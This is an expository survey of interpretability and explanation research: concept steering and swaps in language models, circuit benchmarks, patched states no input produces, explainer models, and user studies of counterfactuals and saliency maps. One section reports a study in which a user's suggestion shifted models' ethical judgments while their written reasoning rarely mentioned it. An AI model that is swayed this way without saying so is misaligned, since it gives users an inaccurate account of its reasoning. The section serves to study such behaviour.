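Doumanoglou and colleagues use a steering test by Pfau and colleagues, which measures how the probability of a class changes as the activations move along a concept's direction. The score runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means that the network does not use the concept consistently. A significance test compares the effect with that of random directions. The steering test changes the activations and runs the rest of the network, whereas TCAV estimates a similar effect from a derivative.

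### Swapping concepts in a language model

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, applied such tests to Anthropic's Claude models. They wanted to find the concepts that a model could put into words, whether or not it does so in its answer. They start from the average effect of a layer's activations h on the activations of the last layer:

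J = E[∂h_final/∂h]

The average covers a thousand prompts and includes the effect of each position on all later positions. Combining J with the model's final step, which turns activations into scores for words, gives each word in the vocabulary a direction in that layer. Gurnee and colleagues call the method the Jacobian lens. Averaging over many contexts separates the model's general disposition to say a word from its use of that word in one sentence.

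To swap two concepts, they put the two directions side by side in a matrix V and compute c = V⁺h, the amount of each in the activations (V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V). They then exchange the two amounts:

h_patched = h + V(swap(c) − c)

If the activations contain 6 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant", then after the swap they contain 1 unit of "spider" and 6 of "ant", and everything unrelated to those two directions stays the same.

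Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8 when given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the lens detects it in the middle layers. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the model's internal representation of "spider" for that of "ant", the answer changed to 6. Across 50 prompts with an unspoken intermediate step, such swaps produced the corresponding new answer 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

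The direction for "spider" might contain some of the answer "8", in which case the swap would not be evidence of reasoning. To check this, Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answer, which suggests that the model uses "spider" before it has worked out "8".

Their clearest demonstration that a model can represent a concept without using it involves short passages in languages such as Spanish. They gave Sonnet 4.5 four kinds of task and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the activations each time.

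| Task | "Spanish" present in the activations? | Effect of the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language of the passage | Yes | Answers "French" |
| Answer a question that depends on the language, such as naming an author who wrote in it | Yes | Names Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez |
| Continue the passage | Yes | None: carries on in Spanish |
| Say whether the passage switches language partway through | Yes | None: still detects an inserted French sentence |

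A concept detector would have given the same result for all four. The model uses some information about the language to continue the passage, since it goes on writing Spanish, but it doesn't use this direction to do so. The pattern was consistent across passages, but the experiment covered only eight.

Gurnee and colleagues ran a similar test on line lengths with eleven passages. When the model only had to continue a text with regular line breaks, the lens showed no numbers, and swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties did not move the breaks. When they asked the model for the length of a line, the numbers appeared, and in one case the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65.

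A swap that fails is harder to interpret. In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues exchanged one country, month, animal or number for another in prompts that asked for various facts about it. The answer changed as expected in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the swap was twice as strong. Countries worked best and numbers worst. Either the model handles small numbers some other way, or the lens has the wrong directions for them. The lens is also limited to concepts that match a single entry in the model's vocabulary, and its results for roughly the first third of the layers are mostly unreadable.

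Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten strongest lens directions at each position across a band of layers. The model kept most of its basic abilities but did worse on tasks that required flexible reasoning, according to *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). Gurnee and colleagues invited this commentary, which is mainly about parallels with human consciousness. The method is useful for explanation because a short list of words can name steps in the model's reasoning, and experimenters can check whether each step matters.

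### A shared test of the methods

Gurnee and colleagues tested their own method on tasks they had chosen themselves. A 2025 competition compared several methods on the same tasks. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for four language models, the largest with 8 billion parameters.

Part of the competition concerned *circuits*, the small sets of components that together produce a behaviour. One task uses sentences such as "When Ann and Tom went out, Tom gave a coat to", which the model should complete with "Ann". The organisers tested a proposed circuit by patching everything outside it with values from a counterfactual sentence. If the circuit does the work, the answer should hardly change. They measured how well it does as

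f = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(whole model) − m(nothing))

where m is the margin by which the right answer beats the answer that fits the counterfactual sentence. Suppose the margin is 4 for the whole model, −4 when every component is patched, and 2 when only the circuit is left intact. Then f is (2 + 4)/(4 + 4) = 0.75.

The organisers computed f for circuits of nine sizes, from 0.1 to 50 per cent of the model, and measured how far the resulting curve was from 1. A distance of 0 means the circuits match the whole model.

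| Task and model | Random circuits | Best existing method | Best entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing names, GPT-2 Small | 0.75 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Completing names, Qwen-2.5 | 0.72 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Simple multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 | 0.73 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Simple multiple choice, Llama-3.1 | 0.74 | 0.09 | 0.45 |
| Easy science questions, Gemma-2 | 0.68 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

Most of the gains are small because the existing methods already did well. One successful approach averaged the scores of several methods, and another discarded connections whose contribution changed sign between samples of the data. No method was best in every case. On the names task, a method that traces whole paths through the network did well with GPT-2, scoring 0.02, but much worse with Qwen-2.5, scoring 0.57.

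Arad and colleagues also report the area under the curve, which is higher for circuits that favour the right answer more strongly than the whole model does. The best entry scored 2.43 on the names task with GPT-2. A developer looking for the components that help a model succeed would want a high score. But an auditor who wants to know how the model behaves, including its mistakes, needs circuits that match it, so a score far above 1 would not reassure her.

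The rest of the competition concerned *causal variables*, such as the carried 1 in an addition. For 17 + 25, the units add up to 12, so the model should carry 1 and answer 42. If we replace the carry with its value for 12 + 25, which is 0, the answer should become 32. The score is the percentage of such swaps that produce the expected answer.

The standard method, *distributed alignment search* (DAS), learns to rotate the activations so that a few coordinates represent the variable, then patches only those coordinates. One team entered two extensions of DAS that use non-linear functions. The table gives averages over the layers of Llama-3.1.

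| Variable | Patching all the activations | DAS | Best entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continent of a city | 53 | 75 | 84 |
| Country of a city | 47 | 58 | 70 |
| Language of a city | 47 | 63 | 72 |
| Position of the right answer in a multiple-choice list | 46 | 77 | 81 |
| Carried 1 in an addition | 35 | 54 | 53 |

The entries improved on DAS for facts about cities but not for the carry when adding numbers. With either method, only 65 per cent of the carry swaps worked, even at the best layer. A low score could mean that the method failed to find the carry variable, or that the model doesn't add by carrying.

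A high score isn't conclusive either. Arad and colleagues cite work by Sutter and colleagues showing that a sufficiently flexible non-linear function can find almost any variable, including ones the model doesn't have. The function then does the computation the researchers attribute to the model. The simpler of the two extensions did about as well as the more flexible one, which is somewhat reassuring, but Arad and colleagues still call for more controls.

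The competition is also a small sample, with three teams in one part and one in the other. Many results are missing, perhaps because teams ran out of memory or computing time.

### States that no input produces

A patch combines values from two runs, and the combination may be one that no input would produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, show that this is common. Suppose a model's normal states fill a circle of radius 1. Patching the vertical coordinate of (0, 1) into (1, 0) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. The paper proves that patching coordinates will eventually produce a state outside the normal region unless that region is a box with sides parallel to the axes.

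The first lender's model is such an exception. Incomes and debts can produce any pair of non-negative values for spare income and heavy debt, so patching never creates an impossible state. But in the twin model, the two halves of heavy debt are equal for every real applicant, so setting one to 0 and leaving the other at 2.5 creates a state that no applicant could produce.

This does no harm in the twin, because its score simply adds the two halves. But suppose its formula contained one more term:

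s = h₁ − k₁ − k₂ − 5 + 2 · max(0, k₂ − k₁)

The extra term is always 0 for real applicants, so the lender's decisions are the same as before. But if we patch k₁ to 0, the term becomes 5, the score rises to 2.5, and the lender grants the loan. Patching k₂ to 0 leaves the term at 0 and the score at −2.5. An engineer would conclude that k₁ alone causes the refusal, although the two halves contribute equally to every real decision.

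Grant and colleagues call such a dormant part of a network a *hidden pathway*. They build a small network that contains one and apply a common intervention. To turn inputs of class B into class A, they add the difference between the two classes' average activations. The decision flips as intended, but for one of the inputs it flips only because the intervention activates a unit that is inactive for every natural input. The experiment therefore seems to confirm the researcher's hypothesis about class A, even though the model never works that way on natural inputs. Grant and colleagues also show that a patch can have no visible effect in one context and change the output in another, so tests in a few contexts may miss the problem.

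They then measured three popular methods on trained networks: adding average differences, reconstructing activations with a sparse autoencoder, and a version of DAS. All three produced states that differed in distribution from normal states by more than samples of normal states differed from each other. Grant and colleagues do not conclude that earlier results were wrong. Whether unusual states matter depends on the claim being made. In the first lender's model, adding 1 to both hidden units does not change the score, so it does not undermine a claim about the decision, but it does undermine a claim about either unit.

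They discuss several remedies:

- Experimenters can report how far their patched states depart from normal ones and repeat the test in different contexts.
- They can check whether a patch switches on units that are normally silent.
- They can move each patched state to the nearest blend of normal ones. In the small network, this undoes the misleading flip, but it also undoes the flip for the other class B input, which did not rely on the silent unit.
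- They can train DAS with an extra penalty, the counterfactual latent loss, for patched states that are far from real states with the intended values. For the loan applicant with an h₁ of 5 and an h₂ of 0, such a state would come from someone who earns 35 and owes 10.

In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty of this kind brought the patched states closer to normal without lowering the success rate of the swaps. On artificial data, training with only a modified version of the penalty reduced the distance from 0.032 to 0.007, and the directions it found transferred better to new classes. But a hidden pathway may still be active even when the patched states are close to normal, and Grant and colleagues have no general way to tell harmful departures from harmless ones.

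### Tracing the effect of a suggestion

When a language model writes out its reasoning before answering, two runs can differ in wording by chance, which makes it hard to see what a change in the prompt did. In *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) avoid this by feeding the model the same written response after two different prompts and comparing the probabilities it gives to each next word.

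Im and colleagues asked two models whether a story's author was in the wrong in an ethical conflict. In one condition, the user added that they thought the author was. This suggestion lowered accuracy from 76.2 to 72.6 per cent for a Gemma 4 model and from 72.3 to 62.5 per cent for a DeepSeek model. In a sample of 500 responses from each model, the researchers found only 4 from Gemma and 113 from DeepSeek that mentioned the suggestion, though they acknowledge that their search may have missed some.

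To find where the suggestion acted, they trained a small extra network to edit the activations at one layer so that the model would behave as if the suggestion had been added or removed. They then used integrated gradients to score the edit at each position in the text. High scores clustered on the wording of the question and on filler such as spaces, line breaks and punctuation, rather than on the words that carried the argument.

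The extra network is not part of the original model, so Im and colleagues treated these scores only as a source of hypotheses and tested them by patching the original. They replaced the activations at the question and filler positions with those from the other prompt and measured how much the difference in probabilities shrank. It shrank by 16.2 per cent for Gemma and 19.3 per cent for DeepSeek. These reductions are well above those from patching the same number of random positions, but they leave more than four fifths of the effect unexplained. The study also covered only one kind of suggestion.

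One of their results complicates the advice to keep patched states close to normal ones. The extra network recovered less of the model's behaviour when they trained it to reproduce the other prompt's activations as closely as possible than when they trained it on the output probabilities. For DeepSeek, the figures were 20.4 and 47.8 per cent. Activations can therefore be close to the right ones overall and still differ in ways that affect the output.

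### Models trained to predict the experiments

These experiments take time and expertise, so it would be convenient to get the same information by asking the model, but this works badly unless the model has been specially trained. Dehaene and colleagues mention earlier work from Anthropic in which a language model's explanation of how it had added two numbers had little to do with the method it had used.

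Li and colleagues therefore trained *explainer* models to predict the outcomes of patching. They ran many experiments like the one with Paris and Rome, patching a quarter of the layers at a time, and recorded whether the answer changed and to what. An explainer received a description of each experiment and the patched activations. In the test, its prediction counted as correct only if it matched the whole outcome.

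| Explainer for Qwen3-8B | Patching outcomes predicted exactly | Effects of removing a hint predicted exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

The last column comes from a related experiment with multiple-choice questions that included a hint such as "Hint: A". The explainer had to say how the answer would change without the hint. The researchers chose the questions so that removing the hint changed the answer about half the time, but the untrained model predicted a change in only 8.6 per cent of cases.

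Li and colleagues take the gap between the trained explainers as evidence that a model has privileged access to its own workings. Mayne, Kang and colleagues had drawn a similar conclusion from outputs alone, so checking predictions against changes to the activations is an advance. But the explainer is a copy that training has altered, and it explains the original, so "its own" needs some qualification. In another experiment by Li and colleagues, explainers described what particular directions in Llama-3.1-8B respond to, and the older Llama-3-8B did as well as Llama-3.1-8B itself. The advantage may therefore come from having similar activations, as closely related models do, rather than from self-knowledge.

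More than a third of the predicted patching outcomes were still wrong in some way. A developer could use such an explainer to choose which experiments to run, but she would have to run them before acting on its predictions. Li and colleagues likewise say that anyone using these descriptions for high-stakes decisions must check them against more rigorous methods.

### Who can use the results

Patching is of little use to the applicant, who can't change the hidden units in the lender's model. But a developer at the lender who wants to remove the penalty for heavy debt can patch the units to find out which ones carry it, then patch them again after the repair to check that it worked.

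An auditor may have the same questions as the developer but lack the access to run these experiments. They require reading and overwriting the model's activations, which a service that returns only outputs doesn't allow. Gurnee and colleagues could experiment on Claude because they work at Anthropic. According to the introduction to the external commentary, Neel Nanda, who leads a similar team at Google DeepMind, replicated some of their findings on an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download.

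Even with full access to the model, the experimenter needs training in machine learning to choose the layer, direction and type of intervention, and to judge whether the patched state is realistic. Choosing which inputs to compare may also take knowledge of the subject. For a system that reads X-rays, an engineer might pair scans that differ not only in the finding being studied but also in the patient's age or the machine that took them. A radiologist could select two scans that differ only in that finding, without having to handle the model's activations.

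Some questions about a model can be answered without examining its internal states. Im and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Karvonen and colleagues in which tools that read a language model's activations were no more helpful than its written reasoning for predicting how it would respond to a changed input.

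## Controlled experiments with lay users

An accurate explanation of a model can still teach its reader nothing. To test whether explanations help, researchers show each group of people a different explanation, give every group the same task and compare the results.

What these experiments show depends on what they measure. Suppose the refused applicant learns that she would have got the loan with an income of 45. A researcher could ask whether she finds this explanation satisfying or feels she understands the lender's model, but her answers would be opinions. To test her understanding, the researcher could ask what the lender would decide about someone who earns 45 and owes 20. If she says this person would get the loan, she is wrong, because the toy model gives a score of −10. Someone who predicts a model well may still make bad decisions with it, for instance by relying on a score she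 should have questioned.

### Finding the biases of an image classifier

Sixt and colleagues compared how well counterfactual images, automatically discovered concepts and a plain grid of images sorted by the model's output help people find out what a classifier relies on. The study required pictures that nobody had seen before and a classifier with known biases.

They therefore wrote a program that draws two abstract animals, Peeky and Stretchy. Each has eight blocks, four for the spine and four for the legs. One pair of legs is closer to the middle of the body on a Peeky and further out on a Stretchy. The program also varies the animal's colour (from blue to red), block shape (from cubes to spheres) and posture, as well as the background colour.

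On a scale from 0 to 1, Peekies have a leg position of up to 0.52 and Stretchies of at least 0.48. Between these values an animal is equally likely to be either, so a classifier that used only the legs could do no better than chance. In this overlap, Sixt and colleagues made Stretchies more often red and Peekies more often blue, so colour helped to distinguish them. They also added a weaker bias in block shape. Outside the overlap, Peekies mostly had cubes and Stretchies mostly had rounder blocks, but within it shape was unrelated to the class. Background and posture were always unrelated to the class.

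A network may not learn every bias in its training data, so the researchers changed one attribute of an image at a time and compared the outputs to find out which biases this network had learned.

| Attribute changed | Predictions that flipped | Share of the variation in the score change that the attribute explains |
|---|---|---|
| Leg position | 41.7% | 0.933 |
| Colour | 7.1% | 0.751 |
| Block shape | 3.9% | 0.307 |
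| Bending of the body | 3.6% | 0.000 |
| Background | 2.6% | 0.006 |

Bending the body flipped almost as many predictions as changing the shape of the blocks, but in no consistent direction. Sixt and colleagues therefore counted leg position, colour and shape as relevant, and posture and background as irrelevant. This is reasonable, but a participant who called the background relevant would have been partly right, since changing it occasionally flipped the prediction.

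The researchers recruited 240 people online, all with an academic degree, and gave each person one kind of explanation. Participants watched three short videos, passed comprehension tests and then said whether each of the five attributes was relevant or irrelevant to the system. They earned a 40 pence bonus for each correct answer. The researchers later excluded 48 people whose written reasons were copied or showed a serious misunderstanding of the task, which left 192.

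The grid had 50 images in five columns, from "very certain" Peekies through "unsure" to "very certain" Stretchies. It requires only the model's outputs. The counterfactual display used the invertible network described earlier, and each row showed one animal changing step by step as its score moved from one class to the other. For the concept display, the researchers factorised the activations of a middle layer into ten concepts and kept the five that correlated most with the score. They showed ten example images for each concept, in two rows of five, and highlighted the regions that matched it.

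The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Explanation | People | All attributes | Legs | Colour | Shape | Background | Posture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual images | 62 | 84.5 | 100.0 | 82.3 | 90.3 | 79.0 | 71.0 |
| Sorted grid | 71 | 80.8 | 85.9 | 59.2 | 93.0 | 95.8 | 70.4 |
| Concepts | 59 | 32.2 | 45.8 | 32.2 | 32.2 | 18.6 | 32.2 |

Overall, the counterfactuals did not do significantly better than the grid (P = 0.441), and the concepts did much worse (P < 0.001). The paper's text gives the concepts' overall accuracy as 31.7 per cent, but the five attribute scores average 32.2 per cent.

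The totals for counterfactuals and the grid are similar because two differences in opposite directions offset each other. With counterfactuals, 82.3 per cent of people recognised that colour mattered, against 59.2 per cent with the grid. A row of counterfactuals shows the same animal turning bluer or redder as its class changes, so viewers can see that colour changes with the score. In the grid, colour is only a tendency among 50 animals that also differ in everything else. Many participants expected a relevant attribute to separate the classes without exception, and most of them missed the colour bias. One person who found it correctly described it as a tendency, writing that Peeky "is more likely to be blue in colour".

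Counterfactuals misled people about the background. Participants who saw them scored 79.0 per cent on it, compared with 95.8 per cent for those who saw the grid. Sixt and colleagues used a second network to measure how much each attribute changed along a row. Colour changed by 0.440 on average and the background by only 0.045. Of the participants who saw counterfactuals, 29 wrote that the background did not change and 21 that it did. Of those 21, 12 concluded that it was relevant and 9 that the change was too slight to matter. A counterfactual image doesn't show which of its changes affected the model's output, so viewers have to judge this from the size of each change.

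Both of these differences are statistically significant (P = 0.033 each), though Sixt and colleagues had not planned the comparisons by attribute in advance.

### Why the concepts did so badly

The people who saw concepts scored below the 50 per cent expected from guessing on all five attributes. They had drawn mostly wrong conclusions from the display. Each question had only two possible answers, so we can infer from the scores that about 81 per cent wrongly called the background relevant, while only 32 per cent recognised that colour was.

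Their written reasons suggest why. A highlighted region shows where a concept is, but an animal's colour, shape and posture are all in the same place. One participant decided against the legs because the highlighting always covered at least the whole animal, not just the legs and nearby spine as they had expected. Across all three groups, 38 people expected a relevant attribute to be highlighted completely and consistently.

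Sixt and colleagues tested only one way of discovering concepts and one way of displaying them. The five concepts correlated only weakly with the score (0.21 to 0.34), so even a perfect reader might have learned little from them. An analyst with TCAV could have collected pictures of red animals and tested colour directly, but Sixt and colleagues did not test how people would have understood the result. They did not test saliency maps either. They designed the animals to be difficult for such maps, which also mark regions and so have the same problem with overlapping attributes.

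The question may have put the concepts at a disadvantage. Participants had to say which attributes affect the output, which is a question about the input-output relation, whereas the concepts described one layer's internal states. In Buchholz's terms, the method did not fit the target, so the result does not show that concepts are useless to a person who asks about internal states.

In pilot studies, Sixt and colleagues also asked participants whether a model was fit for deployment. Participants said yes even when they knew it was biased, so the researchers dropped the question.

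Other experiments have used less demanding comparisons than a grid of 50 outputs. Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, generated altered images of Atari games. In one example from Space Invaders, the agent moves left and shoots, but it would move right if a certain enemy were missing. Non-experts in machine learning were better at identifying a flawed agent with these images than with the most similar real game images or with no explanation. The most similar real image may differ from the original in several ways, whereas the generated one is designed to change as little as possible.

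*Beyond Attribution* (2024) suggests that the form in which people see concepts also matters. It compared scores for how much each concept contributed to the model's label with conditions sufficient for that label and with counterfactuals. Participants saw an image with its explanation and predicted whether the model would give new images the same label. Precision was 14.2 per cent higher with counterfactuals than with scores, and 8.1 per cent higher with sufficient conditions. In tests of this kind, precision is usually the share of a person's predictions that are correct, leaving out the images for which they decline to guess. Counterfactuals and sufficient conditions told people directly what would or would not change the label, which is what the task asked them to predict.

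### Three kinds of saliency map

Kares, Speith and colleagues compared Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation and LIME in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (2025). They analysed data from 166 graduates in information and communication technology, about half of whom had never used a saliency map. The participants were closer to future developers than to the general public, but few were experts in reading such maps.

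Each participant saw one kind of map for a standard network that classifies photographs. For each of twelve classes, such as ostriches, they looked at three photographs with their maps and estimated what percentage of photographs in the class the network gets right. They then predicted which of six further photographs it would classify correctly. At the end, they rated their satisfaction and trust.

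| Measure | Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the maps (1 to 5) | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.87 |
| Trust in the maps (1 to 5) | 3.35 | 3.34 | 3.41 |
| Average error in estimated accuracy (percentage points) | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong predictions about single photographs | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Automatic metrics on which the method did best, out of seven | 2 | 4 | 1 |

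The ratings of satisfaction and trust did not differ significantly, so they give a designer no reason to prefer any of the three. The estimates of accuracy did differ, with Grad-CAM ahead of both other methods. For single photographs, its lead was significant only over LIME. These differences are small, and people were wrong about more than a third of the photographs even with the best maps. Kares and colleagues had no group without maps, so their experiment can't show that any of the three is better than no map. They cite work by Colin and colleagues in which Grad-CAM helped people predict one classifier but not two others.

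The last row of the table gives the strongest reason to test a method on people before choosing it. Guided backpropagation did best on four of the seven automatic metrics. One of these is deletion, which blackens the most salient pixels first and records how quickly the network loses confidence. But guided backpropagation failed the randomisation test described earlier. Good scores on common metrics therefore did not guarantee that a map depended on what the network had learned, or that it helped people most.

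Kares and colleagues also looked within each method for metrics associated with better estimates. For guided backpropagation and LIME, maps that did well on deletion were associated with more accurate estimates. But for guided backpropagation, maps that did well on monotonicity, another measure of faithfulness, were associated with less accurate ones. Each association is based on only twelve classes, so some could easily be due to peculiarities of the photographs.

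### Counterfactuals against feature scores and rules

With tabular data, people can read an explanation as a sentence or a short list, so they don't have to interpret highlighted regions. Even so, counterfactuals have not been a clear success.

*Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) compared four kinds of explanation of an AI's assessment of loan applications: feature scores, rules, similar examples and counterfactuals. Participants reported understanding the AI's information less well with counterfactuals than with feature scores (p = 0.015) or with the AI's output alone (p = 0.039). A counterfactual adds a second, imaginary application to the screen, which may make the display harder to follow.

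The comments were more mixed. Six people described the counterfactuals as helpful and easy to read. Twelve called the rules useful and easy to understand, but twelve also complained that the rules were hard to understand because they gave no reasoning. A rule such as "refuse if debt exceeds 12" would describe what the model does without justifying it. All these comments reflect how well people felt they understood the model, and they don't show how well anyone could have predicted it.

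Röber and colleagues measured behaviour instead. They recruited 236 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and randomly gave them SHAP scores, single-point counterfactuals, interval counterfactuals or no explanation. A model predicted house prices in the Netherlands from ten features, such as living area and year of construction. Every counterfactual showed how the house would have to differ for the model to value it €50,000 lower, so the researchers chose the foil for everyone.

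The experiment had three parts, which separate several things that people often mean by understanding and trust.

In the first part, participants estimated the true prices of 20 houses. Each time, they saw the house, the model's prediction and any explanation their group received. Only the interval group did significantly better than the group without explanations, with errors about 0.16 standard deviations smaller on a transformed scale. Errors were smaller by 0.12 standard deviations with single-point counterfactuals (p = 0.079) and by 0.10 with SHAP scores (p = 0.163).

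In the second part, participants saw only the features of 20 more houses and had to predict both the true price and the model's output. They still received feedback and explanations after each answer, but no group did significantly better than another. Reading explanations for 20 houses had apparently not taught people enough about the model to predict its output unaided.

In the third part, participants chose for each of 30 houses whether to let the model estimate the price or estimate it themselves. Their chance of winning a £50 gift card depended on how accurate the results were. The interval group chose the model significantly more often than the group without explanations. This difference disappeared when the researchers hid three of the ten features.

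In the experiment by Röber and colleagues, only the group given interval explanations did significantly better than the group without explanations. The differences between the kinds of explanation were not statistically significant, so the results do not support the paper's conclusion that interval explanations are clearly superior to the others. An estimated effect of 0.16 that reaches significance and one of 0.12 that just misses it may well reflect true effects of the same size.

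It is also unclear whether people were right to rely more on the model. They tended to make larger errors when they estimated prices themselves, so leaving more houses to the model probably helped them here. With a worse model, the same explanations might have misled them. Röber and colleagues did not vary the model's accuracy, which they say would be necessary to find out whether the trust was warranted.

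Their review of earlier work helps explain why counterfactuals have a better reputation than these figures suggest. People consistently rated single-point counterfactuals as useful and satisfying, but objective tests of understanding gave mixed results, and several studies found no improvement.

### Counterfactuals against causes

In these experiments, a *causal explanation* gives the reason for what happened, such as "the bank refused the loan because your income is 40", while a counterfactual explanation would say "the bank would have granted the loan if your income had been 45". *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues, 2025) reports that Warren and colleagues (2023) compared the two in a pair of experiments with over 330 participants. Participants predicted a system more accurately after counterfactuals than after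 causal explanations or no explanation. They also found counterfactuals easier to interpret when the changes involved only categories, such as a yes to a no, than when the changes mixed categories with numbers.

The advantage of counterfactuals for prediction makes sense in the toy model, because "if your income had been 45" gives one point on the boundary between refusal and approval, while "because your income is 40" doesn't show which incomes would be enough.

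In *From Facts to Foils*, Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang (2025) studied which explanations people prefer by showing 17 of their personal contacts six puzzling situations in rooms with automated devices. In one, a participant finds a meeting room locked. The causal explanation is that it is before 8.30 in the morning, and the counterfactual is that the door would be open if it were not before 8.30. In another, the lights are at 70 per cent, and the two explanations cite different factors. The causal explanation is that only one person is in the room, and the counterfactual is that the lights would be at 100 per cent if someone had connected a device to the projector.

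Participants ranked causal explanations, counterfactuals and "no explanation", and neither kind of explanation was a clear favourite. They rated the wording of the causal explanations much higher, at an average of 4.24 out of 5 against 2.94 for the counterfactuals. For usefulness of content, causal explanations averaged 3.53 and counterfactuals 3.65, a difference too small to be meaningful with 17 participants. Causal explanations did better in scenes with time pressure, while counterfactuals did better when a participant wanted to change the situation.

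This pattern fits the philosophical argument that the right explanation depends on the person's goal, but it is weak evidence. Trapp and colleagues told participants that all the explanations were correct and did not test whether anyone understood the rooms better afterwards. The rooms also followed explicit rules written by people rather than a trained model whose workings nobody knew.

### Whether the usual metrics match people's judgments

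Testing explanations on people takes time and money, so most researchers who design counterfactual methods don't do it. Choudhury and colleagues cite a 2021 review by Keane and colleagues in which only 21 per cent of studies of counterfactual methods involved users. The others rely on automatic metrics, mainly proximity (how close the counterfactual is to the person's actual record) and sparsity (how few features change).

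Choudhury and colleagues tested these metrics on people's choices about loans. In a pilot study, 20 crowdworkers saw 20 imaginary refusals, each with two ways of getting the loan, and chose the way they found more acceptable. They chose the option with better proximity about 64 per cent of the time and the option with better sparsity about 69 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. These figures don't apply to all counterfactuals, because the researchers had picked pairs for which ordinary proximity disagreed with their own weighted version.

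Their own version gives each feature i a weight wᵢ for how hard it is to change:

weighted proximity = Σᵢ wᵢ |xᵢ − x′ᵢ| / rangeᵢ

In the toy model, suppose incomes have a range of 100 and debts a range of 25. Without weights, earning another 5 moves the applicant a distance of 5/100 = 0.05, and repaying 2.5 moves her 2.5/25 = 0.10. If she finds income three times as hard to change, weighting it by three raises the first distance to 0.15, and repaying debt becomes the nearer option.

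In the pilot, participants chose the option with the better weighted score only 36 per cent of the time. Their comments showed that they did not share the preferences the researchers had assumed when setting the weights. One, for example, would rather move from a private to a government job than ask for a smaller loan, the opposite of what the researchers had assumed. Participants also ranked the features differently from one another, so no single set of weights could have suited all of them.

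For the main study, Choudhury and colleagues interviewed 41 people recruited through student mailing lists, personal contacts and social media. Each person had two video interviews of about an hour. In the first, they chose one option from each of 25 pairs, and the researchers used these choices to estimate that person's weights. In the second, participants saw 15 new pairs in which ordinary proximity and their personal weights ranked the options differently. Their choices matched their personal weights 80.2 per cent of the time.

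The second interview also showed limits on what people would accept. The interviewer raised the required change in small steps, for example from an income of $5,500 a month to $6,000 and then $6,500, until the participant switched to the other option or rejected both. One person would not consider a credit score above 780, because reaching it would take years of on-time payments. Another couldn't see how to raise an income by more than 20 per cent without changing jobs. Rounding the amounts made no difference, as participants chose the rounded versions 50.6 per cent of the time.

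Choudhury and colleagues used these results to build a two-step model of how people choose. The model first removes every option that exceeds one of the person's limits, then picks the remaining option with the lowest personal weighted proximity. It predicted 27 of 32 choices correctly (84.4 per cent), but the researchers acknowledge that they developed it from the same data, so it needs a test on new people.

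*Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026) examined whether explanations seemed good to people, whereas Choudhury and colleagues asked which change people would rather make. In the 2026 study, 167 online participants rated 85 counterfactuals about poisonous mushrooms, obesity and heart disease. They judged whether the model's prediction seemed accurate and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying. The researchers averaged these five ratings and compared them with seven metrics.

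Across all 85 explanations, only the trust score correlated significantly with the average rating, at 0.307. This score is high when the counterfactual lies much closer to training examples of its predicted class than to those of any other class. The other six metrics all had correlations below 0.1 in absolute value.

Some correlations were stronger within single datasets, but they contradicted each other. The metric for how unrelated the changed features are to one another correlated negatively with ratings for mushrooms and positively for obesity. Liedeker and colleagues infer that people wanted few and small changes for mushrooms and fuller explanations for obesity. That inference depends on how they coded the answers. Participants marked 1 for "definitely yes" and 4 for "definitely no", and the published averages appear to keep this order. If the correlations do too, the preferences were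 reversed. Either way, a designer could not use the same metric for both datasets.

Combining the metrics did not help much. The researchers tried all 127 combinations with five kinds of statistical model, and most predicted the ratings worse than guessing the average. In the example they describe in most detail, the best combination explained about a third of the variation in satisfaction with the heart disease explanations. With only 25 to 30 explanations per dataset, the study could reliably detect only large correlations, so it may have missed modest ones. But a metric with only a modest correlation would be a poor substitute for asking people.

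Part of the difficulty is that people disagreed about the same explanation. A metric that gives each counterfactual a single number can at best match the average opinion. The personal weights in the loan study avoid this problem but require an hour-long interview.

Proximity and sparsity may still matter for whether a person can learn the model's behaviour from a counterfactual, which neither study tested. A reader could dislike a counterfactual because the change it describes is too demanding, and still learn from it exactly where the lender's threshold is.

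### From crowdworkers to real applicants

The participants who looked for biases in the animal classifier did the work of an auditor, and those who decided whether to rely on the house-price model were users. Only in the loan study by Choudhury and colleagues did participants take the part of decision-subjects, and they only imagined that a bank had refused them. The experiments therefore provide less evidence about people affected by decisions than their number suggests.

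Participants who imagine being refused a loan lack much of a real applicant's knowledge and motivation. A real applicant can check the explanation against her own records and notice that the bank has her income wrong. She may want to contest the decision, which the participants had no reason to do. She also has to carry out the advice, whereas a participant can say she would rather change jobs than borrow less without having to look for a job. None of the studies followed anyone to see whether they acted on the advice.

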